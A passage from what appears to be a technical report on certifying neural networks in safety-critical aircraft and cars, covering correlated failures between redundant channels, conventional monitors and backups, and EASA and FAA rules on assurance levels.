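| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Numerical estimates by 15 models | Error correlation of 0.59 between different models |

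In the legal study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Given the correlation in the estimation study, 30 estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

The freight train calculation shows what such correlations would mean for safety. If each channel misses a share p of obstacles and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss one is:

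P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With the study's 4% miss rate, and with the three modules still independent of each other, the results are as follows.

| Correlation within each module | One module misses an obstacle | Hazard rate with three modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |

A correlation of 0.25 is enough to exceed the limit. The detector is even more sensitive to causes that affect all three modules. At two encounters a day, the limit allows the train to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 830,000 appeared in a scene where all six channels failed, those misses alone would reach the limit.

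### A neural network against a conventional program

These correlations are all between learned models. A network may have less in common with a conventional program, but none of the experiments above tested such a pair. The two closest studies, on the freight train and the lidar program, do not give a joint failure rate.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar program by itself on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that a car might hit. The program detected 7,402 by their automatic criteria. They inspected the other 163 by hand and accepted them all as detected. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into several parts.

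The program missed none of the 7,565 obstacles. If these were independent samples, that would show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the labels show the same objects in successive frames. All ten cases of splitting, for example, involved the same vehicle.

The mathematical analysis is more valuable than the test. Bansal and colleagues derived the minimum obstacle height that the program is certain to detect at each distance. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect channel needs evidence of this kind. But the derivation assumes that every laser beam that hits a solid object returns a strong enough signal, so it does not apply in fog, dust, smoke or rain, or to surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. It also considers only missed obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022), which builds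 the same program into a safety layer for cars, acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the features that reduce false alarms.

### How much test data would settle the question?

Suppose engineers wanted to show that one neural and one conventional channel could together meet the freight train limit. The pair may miss at most one obstacle in 830,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per obstacle. If the pair's true joint miss rate were p, it would get through N independent tests without a joint miss with probability (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

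(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 3/p (approximately)

With p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, N is about 2.5 million, so the engineers would need that many different obstacle encounters, with at least one channel detecting the obstacle every time. One train that met two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to supply them.

If the two channels failed independently, each would need a miss rate of only about one in 900, because 1/900 × 1/900 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Testing them separately would take about 3,400 obstacle images per channel, or 6,800 in total.

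However, the engineers would first have to prove independence. The smaller test is justified only if the correlation between the two channels' failures is no larger than about 0.001, the same size as each channel's miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues derive a formula for the number of images this proof needs. It gives about 3.2 million even if the true correlation is zero, slightly more than testing the pair directly would need. The lowest correlations in their experiments would reduce the data requirement by no more than a factor of ten.

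A test with a few thousand images can still provide enough evidence to reject a claim of independence before the train carries any freight. If two channels each missed 4% of obstacles and their misses had a correlation of 0.25, both channels would miss the same 34 or so obstacles out of 3,000, compared with about five if their misses were independent.

### Outside the design domain

The measured correlation between the two channels' failures depends on how often hard inputs occur. Burton notes that developers can never fully characterise how often each input occurs in a complex setting such as automated driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

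Suppose that each channel misses 4% of obstacles inside the design domain and that the two fail independently there. Suppose also that one obstacle in a hundred appears on snow-covered track, which the developers left out of that domain. Each channel misses half of these obstacles, and both miss the same 40%. Each channel's overall miss rate rises only from 4% to about 4.5%, but the joint miss rate more than triples, from 0.16% to 0.56%. Monitoring the channels separately would hardly reveal the rise in joint misses.

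The correlation between failures can also decrease outside the domain. Low sun could dazzle the network's camera without affecting the conventional program's lidar, so only the network would fail. Fog could affect both sensors. Engineers cannot predict from clear-weather tests whether the correlation will rise or fall, because those tests include neither condition.

Lohn found that a network's performance declines gradually as inputs become less like the training data, so there may be no obvious point at which the measured correlation stops applying. A system can try to detect unfamiliar inputs and fall back to a safe state, which for a freight train means stopping. But both channels then depend on that detector to recognise when the train has left the design domain.

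## How much of the safety work must the conventional channel do?

If a neural network's errors could be catastrophic, the conventional channel must be able to prevent the accident by itself, and its developers must build it to the full assurance level. The network can then have a lower level. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving that two detectors seldom fail together, because the conventional channel does not have to do the network's job. It only has to recognise dangerous answers or do something safe instead, although for some functions that is just as hard.

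### Monitor, backup and wrapper

Fenn and colleagues analyse how four aviation designs would work around a neural network. Suppose a pilotless air taxi has a network that chooses a heading and a rate of climb or descent from camera images. If the network steered the taxi into a hillside, everyone on board would die, so the function gets level A.

A monitor could compare each command with a terrain map and the taxi's position, and block any command that would bring the taxi too close to the ground. In its simplest form, a monitor needs a specification of how the outputs should depend on the inputs. Checking that a value lies in a plausible range is easy but not enough, because an ordinary rate of descent is fatal in front of a hill. The monitor may also need information about where the network performs badly, and every extra rule makes the monitor harder to verify. Blocking a command leaves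 the taxi with none, so a monitor by itself suits only functions whose loss is less serious than their malfunction.

A backup protects against loss of the function. It must be able to fly the taxi, or at least do something simpler, such as climb to a safe height and fly to a fixed landing site. In this design the network has to detect its own failure, shut itself down and alert the backup. That is a weak point, because a network will usually give an answer to an image unlike any in its training without any sign that something is wrong. In a conventional system, ARP4754A allows level A for the main channel and C for the backup. Fenn and colleagues reverse this for a network, which puts the backup at A. They add that engineers must consider how often the backup would be in control. Passengers might accept a diversion once a year but not every day.

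Designers more often combine the two, so that a monitor judges the network and switches to the backup. The monitor can get its information in several ways:

- It can examine the network's inputs, if its designers know which inputs the network handles badly.
- It can examine the outputs, if its designers can define a safe output. This is difficult when the monitor cannot see what the network was responding to.
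- It can use separate sensors to detect conditions that degrade the network, such as poor light. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) object that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's.

In each case, much of the information the monitor depends on comes from developing and testing the network. If the network's developers do that work at level C, a level A monitor relies on level C evidence.

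Runtime assurance is the general form of this combination. Monitors with trusted inputs check the network's inputs and outputs, and can switch to one or more alternatives to it. The monitors, the switch and the alternatives together form a wrapper. Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that this works in aviation compelling, and cite an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

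If the wrapper's monitor receives images that the neural network's pre-processing has already shrunk, the pre-processing needs level A too. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so using one would mean developing a learned component to level A, which the wrapper was supposed to avoid.

| Arrangement | What the conventional part must know | Levels for a level A function |
|---|---|---|
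| Monitor | Which outputs are safe for the current inputs | Monitor A, network C |
| Backup | How to do the job, or a simpler version of it | Backup A, network C |
| Monitor and backup | Which outputs are safe, when to switch and how to carry on | Monitor and backup A, network C |
| Runtime assurance | The same, using inputs it can trust | Whole wrapper A, network C |

For road vehicles, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) also recommends considering monitors to reduce the trust that learned components need, but warns against assuming that failures are independent. A later report for the British defence laboratory Dstl (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) divides the monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

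### Sharing out level A and ASIL D

The air taxi would crash if it followed a dangerous command or had no command. It follows a dangerous command only if the network produces one and the monitor fails to block it, so {network, monitor} is one functional failure set. It has no command if the backup fails after the network has stopped or after the monitor has wrongly blocked the network, which gives two more sets, {network, backup} and {monitor, backup}. If the members of each set are independent, engineers can choose between these assurance level assignments (the numbers are DO-178C objectives).

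| Part | A + C | B + B |
|---|---|---|
| Network | C (62) | B (69) |
| Monitor | A (71) | B (69) |
| Backup | A (71) | B (69) |

With the network at C, the monitor must be at A to satisfy the first set, and the backup must be at A to satisfy the second. Raising the network to B lets both drop to B, but this is a poor trade because the monitor and the backup each have two fewer objectives while the network has seven more. Someone independent must also check 21 of the network's objectives instead of 8. The extra work is all on the network, which is the component engineers know least about verifying.

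ISO 26262 seems more favorable, but it also places demands on the network. Suppose the requirement that a car must not drive into an obstacle in its lane carries ASIL D. Under B(D) + B(D), the conventional channel could drop two levels, but the network would have to meet the requirement by itself, and its developers would have to follow ISO 26262's software process at ASIL B.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains why that process does not suit a network. Engineers have no complete specification to test against, and they can seldom trace a wrong output to its cause. After any retraining, they must revalidate the whole system because they cannot tell which behaviour has changed. These problems would remain at ASIL A, so they also rule out C(D) + A(D).

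That leaves D(D) + QM(D). Morikawa and Matsubara describe the equivalent design, in which the developers establish independence, build a monitor to the original ASIL and treat the network as if it had no safety role. They also consider using three or more different networks with no monitor. They warn that each network might still need measures against systematic failure at the original ASIL, so adding networks does not clearly make any of them easier to develop.

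The plausible split is therefore the unequal one under both standards, and it saves the conventional channel's developers nothing.

### Three conditions for a network at level C

For a wrapper at level A, Fenn and colleagues give three conditions that current aviation practice would impose:

1. The network's developers must meet at least level C, and engineers must not already have taken credit for the architecture higher up in the design.
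2. The wrapper must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They consider the third achievable in principle, by partitioning or isolating the two. They doubt the first two.

The first is doubtful because there is no agreed way to demonstrate that a learned component has reached a given level. Even Level C, which is less demanding than Level A, includes traceability and coverage objectives that suit neural networks poorly.

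The second condition is necessary even though ARP4754A does not require a perfect monitor. Suppose the air taxi's terrain map leaves out cranes. Even a monitor working exactly as designed would then let the network fly into a crane. The network is the only member of the functional failure set for that accident, so it needs level A. The same applies to any dangerous error outside the monitor's specification.

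Designers would therefore have to specify every kind of dangerous error in advance. Fenn and colleagues point out that the operational design domain can be hard to define completely for a function that interprets camera images. Even inside the domain, a network can fail on an image much like those it trained on. Designers can't foresee such failures, so they can't write rules for them. A monitor that checks the consequences of a command has an advantage, because it can reject a descent into a hill whatever caused the network to command it.

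### Could the monitor replace the network?

A monitor that recognised every wrong answer could seemingly also produce the right ones. If so, engineers could use the monitor's answers and leave the network out. Fenn and colleagues raise this objection to designs whose backup can perform the whole function, asking why anyone would then need AI.

The objection is strongest for perception. If a network reports that a landing pad is clear, a monitor can confirm this only by independently checking the pad for obstacles. A monitor that could do that everywhere would be a complete obstacle detector.

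It is much weaker when many answers are acceptable. Safety requires every command the monitor accepts to be safe in the current situation. The monitor need not find the best command or accept every safe one. The air taxi's monitor might accept only commands that clear all terrain by 300 metres, a check that needs little more than a map and the aircraft's position. The network would choose among those commands to save energy and avoid turbulence. Checking is easier than performing the task here, and the rule may be simple enough for the kind of proof that a possibly perfect channel needs.

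A safe fallback helps with perception as well. The landing monitor does not have to recognise people, luggage and birds if the taxi can simply go around whenever anything sticks up from the pad. The driverless freight train has an even easier fallback, since it can stop. The monitor can then be crude, provided it errs on the safe side. The taxi relies on this conventional channel for safety and on the network to be useful. But each false alarm uses up charge, and a taxi that keeps going around will eventually run out.

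So the objection holds where only one answer is acceptable and there is no safe fallback, but not where the monitor can accept a simple subset of the safe answers or where refusing to act is safe.

Some designs rely less on the conventional part, but they also protect against fewer failures. Groß and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing a network's estimate with a worst-case value whenever the network reports high uncertainty. For example, if the estimate of how slippery the road is has high uncertainty, the car assumes that the road is very slippery. Fenn and colleagues object that a network can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty, in which case the rule does nothing. Schuster and colleagues (2022) enlarge the boxes that a network draws around objects by an amount that provably covers the positioning errors measured during training. This protects against small errors in an object's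 position, but not against a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

### Safety Nets: a table of known errors

The planned collision avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots using a table that scores every possible advisory, such as a strong left turn, for each combination of distance, direction and other variables. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

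Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, fix those entries in a simple way:

1. They train networks on every entry in the table.
2. They run the trained networks on every entry again and compare the results with the table.
3. They store the correct advisory for each entry that a network gets wrong.
4. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and looks in the stored list first. It consults a network only if the entry is not in the list.

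One Safety Net was built for horizontal advisories and one for vertical advisories, using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The last row of the table follows from the number of grid points.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
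| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of correct advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems give the table's answer at every grid point, and a lookup takes well under a millisecond. The guarantee does not cover the space between points. The horizontal grid has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, and an aircraft whose angle falls between two values gets the advice for the nearer one. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring scores. An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021) covered continuous regions, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

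The method does not require the two parts to be independent. The stored list consists of the network's own errors, so it depends directly on the network. The method works because the right answer at every grid point is already known and a computer can check every point, but nobody has a comparable table of right answers for camera images.

The network doesn't qualify for a lower level this way either. Fenn and colleagues concluded that Damour and colleagues' version is effectively a single channel. For any input, either the network or the table supplies the answer and nothing checks it in flight, so both keep the full level. Christensen and colleagues argue that even a poor network could meet EASA's verification objectives, because the list covers all its errors. The two positions are compatible, because exhaustive checking makes the full level easier to reach without lowering it, much as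 it does for a device simple enough to test completely.

The case for using a network at all is weaker than Christensen and colleagues suggest. They compare their totals with the 4 GiB table, but that table covers far more situations than their simplified systems, one of which fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Their design only looks up the nearest grid point, so a plain list of correct advisories would behave identically and be smaller than either Safety Net. They estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories, so the plain list would shrink to about 17 MiB. Compression might be worthwhile for the full horizontal system, which would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table. They have not yet tested it at that scale, and they say their sizes are no guide to a production system.

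### The runway sign classifier: two networks and a comparison

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, gave the conventional part much less to do. Their system reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera so that an aircraft about to cross a holding position without clearance can warn its pilots or brake automatically. They assigned this function level C.

Two networks process each image. One locates and classifies signs in a single step, and the other first proposes regions and then examines them. Different people developed the two networks, using different software and training images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the results and passes on the first network's result if both networks detect the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

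This is the equal split applied to a less critical function. ARP4754A lets two independent members at level D share a level C function, and the team had already worked out how to develop a network to level D. They analysed 23 of the objectives that apply at level C but not at D. By their count, they met 14 directly and four by testing the network models instead of the final code. They used the architecture to justify the other five, which include the objectives on traceability and test coverage.

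The team calls the system "certifiable" in the title based on its own analysis, not an authority's decision. That analysis is weakest on the independence of the networks. The monitor has no information about signs, so if both networks make the same mistake, it passes on their shared answer. The paper lists many differences between the networks but doesn't report how often they are wrong together. Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated failures even in networks with different structures and training data.

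Dmitriev and colleagues also chose the monitor's threshold for convenience. They set it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not derive it from the size of error that would be dangerous. The monitor measures agreement on position by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. The threshold was 0.32, and the average on the test images was 0.66.

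The approach is hard to extend to more critical functions, because both networks would then need to be above level D. Engineers also could not use this pair as the level C member beneath a level A wrapper, because they would be taking credit for the architecture twice. The team plans to work on a version for autonomous taxiing, which they expect to need level A or B.

### Synergistic Simplex: using some of the network's answers

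A conventional channel that uses none of the network's output may be too cautious to be useful. Perception Simplex, the automotive safety layer built on the lidar program from the previous section, stops the car when the network has missed an obstacle. But it has no lane information, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the network's lane detections. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and does not respond to anything beyond that. Before overriding the car, it can also report the obstacle to the planning software and request a new route, which it then checks.

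Safety designs usually forbid a monitor from relying on unverified outputs, but Bansal and colleagues allow it under one condition. They draw a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. The safety layer may use a function's output only if no path of arrows connects that function with the monitored one, in either direction. For example, it may use lane detection when monitoring obstacle detection if neither depends on the other. It may not use an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.

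Under this condition, they prove that a fault in obstacle detection alone still cannot cause unsafe behaviour. The comparison changes when lane detection is faulty too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's actions unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault spreads to the safety layer. The last column uses the illustrative values f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

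| Design | Probability of unsafe behaviour when both are faulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 |

The benefit appeared in small simulations, with ten runs of each design in each test. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car with no safety layer crashed every time, while the car with either safety design always stopped. When the missed obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs because it kept braking unnecessarily. The design with lane information completed seven. In a separate simulator, where the planning software could respond to warnings about an obstacle ahead, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

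These results assume that obstacles don't move, that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, just as a car without brakes is. But carmakers know how to develop brakes to ASIL D, and nobody has shown how to do that for a learned lane detector. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the car's lane, the safety layer may only release the accelerator where Perception Simplex would have braked. Two learned functions can then cause a collision with no conventional part at fault. In an aircraft, ARP4754A would require one of them to be at level A or both at level B.

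Their condition is also narrower than independence in ARP4754A or ISO 26262. It rules out a path between the two functions but allows a common cause of both. In the simulations, one driving model produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could spoil both outputs even though neither depends on the other. A dependent failure analysis would have to rule out such causes before the safety layer could use the lanes.

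## What do authorities and standards bodies accept today?

EASA currently accepts neural networks in aircraft only at level C or below. Its wording does not make clear whether a network may be assigned level C because an independent conventional channel is at level A. The FAA decides project by project and has started with a function at level D. The automotive standards set no comparable limit.

EASA's limits come from Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), which gives guidance for machine-learning applications. The paper is not a regulation, and EASA does not yet consider it definitive or detailed guidance. It can still affect projects, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles how a particular applicant will deal with an issue. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its earlier concept papers through special conditions,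 which are requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

Issue 02 applies only where a person can still intervene. EASA sorts systems into AI levels, which are separate from the assurance levels. A Level 1 system informs or advises its user. A Level 2 system can decide and act, but the user can step in at any time. A Level 3 system acts with little or no human oversight. The pilotless air taxi from the previous section would be at Level 3, so Issue 02 does not cover it, regardless of how good its monitor is.

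### The ceiling at level C

EASA sets its limits for the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains a machine-learning model together with its pre-processing and post-processing. A constituent may contain several items, including ordinary software. EASA lets engineers use ARP4754B, with adaptation, to assign levels from the whole system down to the constituent. It then adds three rules:

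- No constituent may contain an item with an IDAL of A or B.
- "No assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents."
- If a system has several constituents, the safety analysis may give them different levels.

EASA says it set the limits because it lacks operational experience with the guidance, and because there is a lack of methods for meeting some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

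Under the ceiling, EASA will not accept a constituent that contains a level A item, so engineers have to put a level A monitor outside the constituent. The monitor also needs its own path from the sensors, because sharing the network's pre-processing would bring level A into the constituent again.

A level A monitor cannot be a trained model either. EASA expects applicants to detect inputs outside the operational design domain, and suggests that a detector for unfamiliar data could do this for camera images. If that detector is a trained model, the same limit on assurance level applies to it.

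### Does the ban cover the whole constituent?

The ban on reductions clearly applies inside a constituent. If a constituent contains a network and a routine that discards implausible results, engineers cannot assign the network level D on the grounds that the routine, at level C, would catch its errors.

A conventional channel outside the neural network is a harder case. Suppose an airliner's network works out the aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images, and a wrong position could cause a crash. A separate conventional monitor compares each position with the radio landing signals and rejects any that conflict. ARP4754A would allow level A for the monitor and level C for the network, the lowest level it permits for any member when a failure could be catastrophic.

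On a narrow reading, EASA allows this too. Engineers first assign level C to the whole constituent under the ordinary aviation rules, then develop every item inside it to level C without further reductions. The word "within" supports this reading. EASA's reference to ARP4754B also supports it, because the method EASA recognises includes credit for independence. EASA also lists independence requirements that "support the architecture" among the normal results of a safety assessment.

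On a broad reading, EASA forbids lowering the network's IDAL from A to C, wherever the monitor is, because an IDAL belongs to an item and the network is an item within a constituent. The ban also has more effect on this reading. Items at A and B are already excluded, so on the narrow reading the ban only stops engineers from lowering a C to a D or less, whereas on the broad reading it stops them from avoiding that exclusion by relabelling a level A network as level C.

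The difference is largest for the most dangerous functions. The middle column of the table applies when the channels are independent and no member's own effects require a higher level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Narrow reading: ban applies only inside the constituent | Broad reading: ban applies to the constituent's own level too |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Network at C beside a conventional channel at A | Not accepted, because the network needs A |
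| Hazardous | Network at C beside another member at C, or at D beside a conventional channel at B | Not accepted, because the network needs B |
| Major | Network at C by itself, or at D beside another member at D | Network at C |

The runway sign classifier has two level D networks sharing a level C function. Whether this reduction is allowed depends on where the boundary between constituents is drawn. The narrow reading allows it if each network is its own constituent, but neither reading allows it if both networks belong to one constituent.

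Industry engineers lean towards the broad reading. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that EASA allows no credit or reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". They add that the network needs the full rigour of its "assigned level", which leaves open how engineers may assign that level. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so their interpretation is informed but isn't EASA's.

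The narrow reading fits EASA's wording slightly better, but the broad one fits its reasoning, because EASA says it lacks experience with networks and a level A monitor doesn't provide any. A manufacturer that wants to use the A and C combination would be unwise to design an aircraft around it before agreeing the point with EASA in a certification review item.

### A check for correlated errors

Even if EASA accepts the combination, the applicant has to show that it works. EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function in independent items to make sure they get the improvement they expect, and suggests checking that items required to be independent have "uncorrelated errors".

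This goes beyond the common mode analysis in ARP4754A because engineers also compare the channels' results. Knight and Leveson used this kind of comparison to find programs that failed on the same inputs.

The check matters more because EASA departs from the usual practice of not quantifying software reliability. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants applicants to use a network's measured performance to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure will occur. One suggested method takes the network's error on the data used to develop it and adds a margin, the "generalisation gap", for how much worse the network may do on new data. If a network is wrong on 1% of the development images and the gap is at most half a percentage point, engineers assume an error rate of 1.5%. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating such probabilities to safety analysis is challenging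 and needs further investigation.

Engineers still cannot just multiply this estimate by the conventional channel's failure rate. EASA notes that its error estimates are averages, and an average does not show the hard inputs on which both channels fail.

EASA sets no threshold or sample size for the check. As in the freight train example, applicants can show that a pair is bad much more easily than they can prove that it is good. The check also suits duplicated detectors better than simple monitors. If a monitor only enforces a limit, applicants should measure how many of the network's dangerous errors get past it.

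### Credit that does not lower a level

A conventional channel can also help a network's developers in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the ban. EASA replaces much of conventional development assurance with "learning assurance", planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. In Issue 02, EASA allows architectural changes to make up for learning assurance or explainability objectives that developers can only partly meet.

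If the developers of a level C network cannot fully explain why it produces certain outputs, a conventional monitor that limits the effect of a wrong output might make up for the gap. The network would remain at level C, and EASA does not let a monitor make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself. The monitor would bring a smaller benefit than a reduction from level A to C, but it would address the problem, identified by Fenn and colleagues, that nobody knows how to meet every level C objective with a network.

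EASA is more lenient with AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For example, a network that marks possible cracks in photographs of an engine might need no qualification if an inspector still examines every photograph. If the inspector looks only at the marked photographs, a crack that the network missed could go unnoticed.

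The reasoning resembles the D(D) + QM(D) split in ISO 26262, in which the element with full assurance meets the whole requirement by itself. This reasoning works for tools because people on the ground often have time to check every output. In flight, an equally complete check may mean performing the function twice.

### What EASA has proposed since

EASA has published two further documents that could change these limits.

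| Document | Published | Status in September 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept Paper* Issue 02 | March 2024 | Final, but not a regulation | Guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act |
| *Concept Paper* Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Proposal | Adds AI Level 3 and further techniques |

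EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. The draft covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, so the pilotless air taxi would fall within its scope. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's draft also proposes a new one-level reduction for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, could not take the level below a fixed minimum, and would need approval from an EASA governance board. The post covers only the draft's opening chapters, so it is weak evidence about the detailed rules.

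If the account is right, this "net safety benefit" argument differs from the argument for independence. Suppose a network warns helicopter pilots of power lines they would otherwise not see. Its warnings might prevent enough accidents to justify developing it less rigorously, even if nothing checked its mistakes. Architectural credit depends on a second channel catching those mistakes, whether or not the network makes flying safer. A manufacturer could not use the new reduction to justify a level C network for a catastrophic function, because the proposal excludes such functions and lowers the level by only one step.

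The blog post also describes "delegated oversight" for systems that run without any human, in which an independent system would watch the AI in place of a person. This resembles the monitors in the previous section, but its purpose is to meet a legal requirement for human oversight. Meeting that requirement does not by itself qualify the network for a lower assurance level.

The Notice of Proposed Amendment, which contains general specifications for AI in aviation, is closer to becoming law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the second notice would link the specifications to existing aviation regulations. EASA also said the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system could be, and would prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn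 in service.

On the first of those limits, the proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and uses assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* on the drone website 120magl. If the exclusion applies to the whole system, an airliner's landing guidance would fall outside the specifications even with a level A monitor beside the network. If it applies only to what the network could cause once the monitor is in place, the combination might still qualify. The final wording on this point matters as much to the A and C combination as the ban in Issue 02 does.

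The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators must certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Adding a conventional monitor would not resolve the objection to black boxes, because the network would be as opaque as before.

### A method for level C

Aviation engineers also need an agreed way to show that a network has reached level C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, in which regulators take part, has been writing one, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first edition was due in mid-2026 and would cover only IDAL C and D. The committee had not agreed on any guidance for A or B.

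The draft leaves the system safety process in ARP4754B largely unchanged and adds a layer between the system and its software and hardware. In this layer, engineers treat the model and its data processing as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. They define what the constituent must do and how its parts fit together.
2. They collect and check the data, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
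3. They build, train and verify the model.
4. They implement the model in ordinary software and hardware, using the existing standards for each.
5. They check in the complete system that the implemented model still performs like the trained one.

The last step is necessary because developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. Checking only the smaller computer's software or hardware would not show that the conversion preserved the network's performance.

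Although ARP6983 is limited to levels C and D, it would be useful for architectural credit because the network in an A and C combination needs only level C. It would give engineers a way to develop that network, which would address the first condition that Fenn and colleagues set for a network at level C. Engineers would still have to work out how to specify every dangerous error for the monitor, and in Europe they would still need EASA to accept the narrow reading.

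EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and wanted it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objected that the draft focused on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model.

### The FAA's first case

The FAA has not written a general limit like EASA's. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for starting with narrow, less critical functions and learning from them, within existing rules wherever possible. When those rules are not enough, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for the project and record it in an issue paper.

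Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends the best cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because it only advises pilots, who decide whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the sources and preparation of its training data, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy its requirements.

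This is the clearest American precedent for a network in an aircraft, but it does not support using a second channel to lower a network's level. Collins received no relief from the normal assurance requirements for the network. The function starts at level D because pilots can ignore a bad recommendation, so its consequences are slight. In an architectural split, by contrast, the consequences stay catastrophic, and the argument for a lower level is that two channels are unlikely to fail together.

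The FAA has also told manufacturers which properties of a trained model it wants evidence about:

| Property | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
| Confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms |
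| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

All six describe a single model. Two channels could each do well on all six and still fail on the same images, so an applicant who wanted credit for the pair would have to propose further evidence.

Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers and suppliers in Europe had applied to EASA for approval of AI systems, and they expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. They gave no example of either authority approving a product in which a conventional channel justified a lower level for a network. The argument for the A and C combination therefore still rests on the rules, with no known precedent among the cases they describe.

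### Cars

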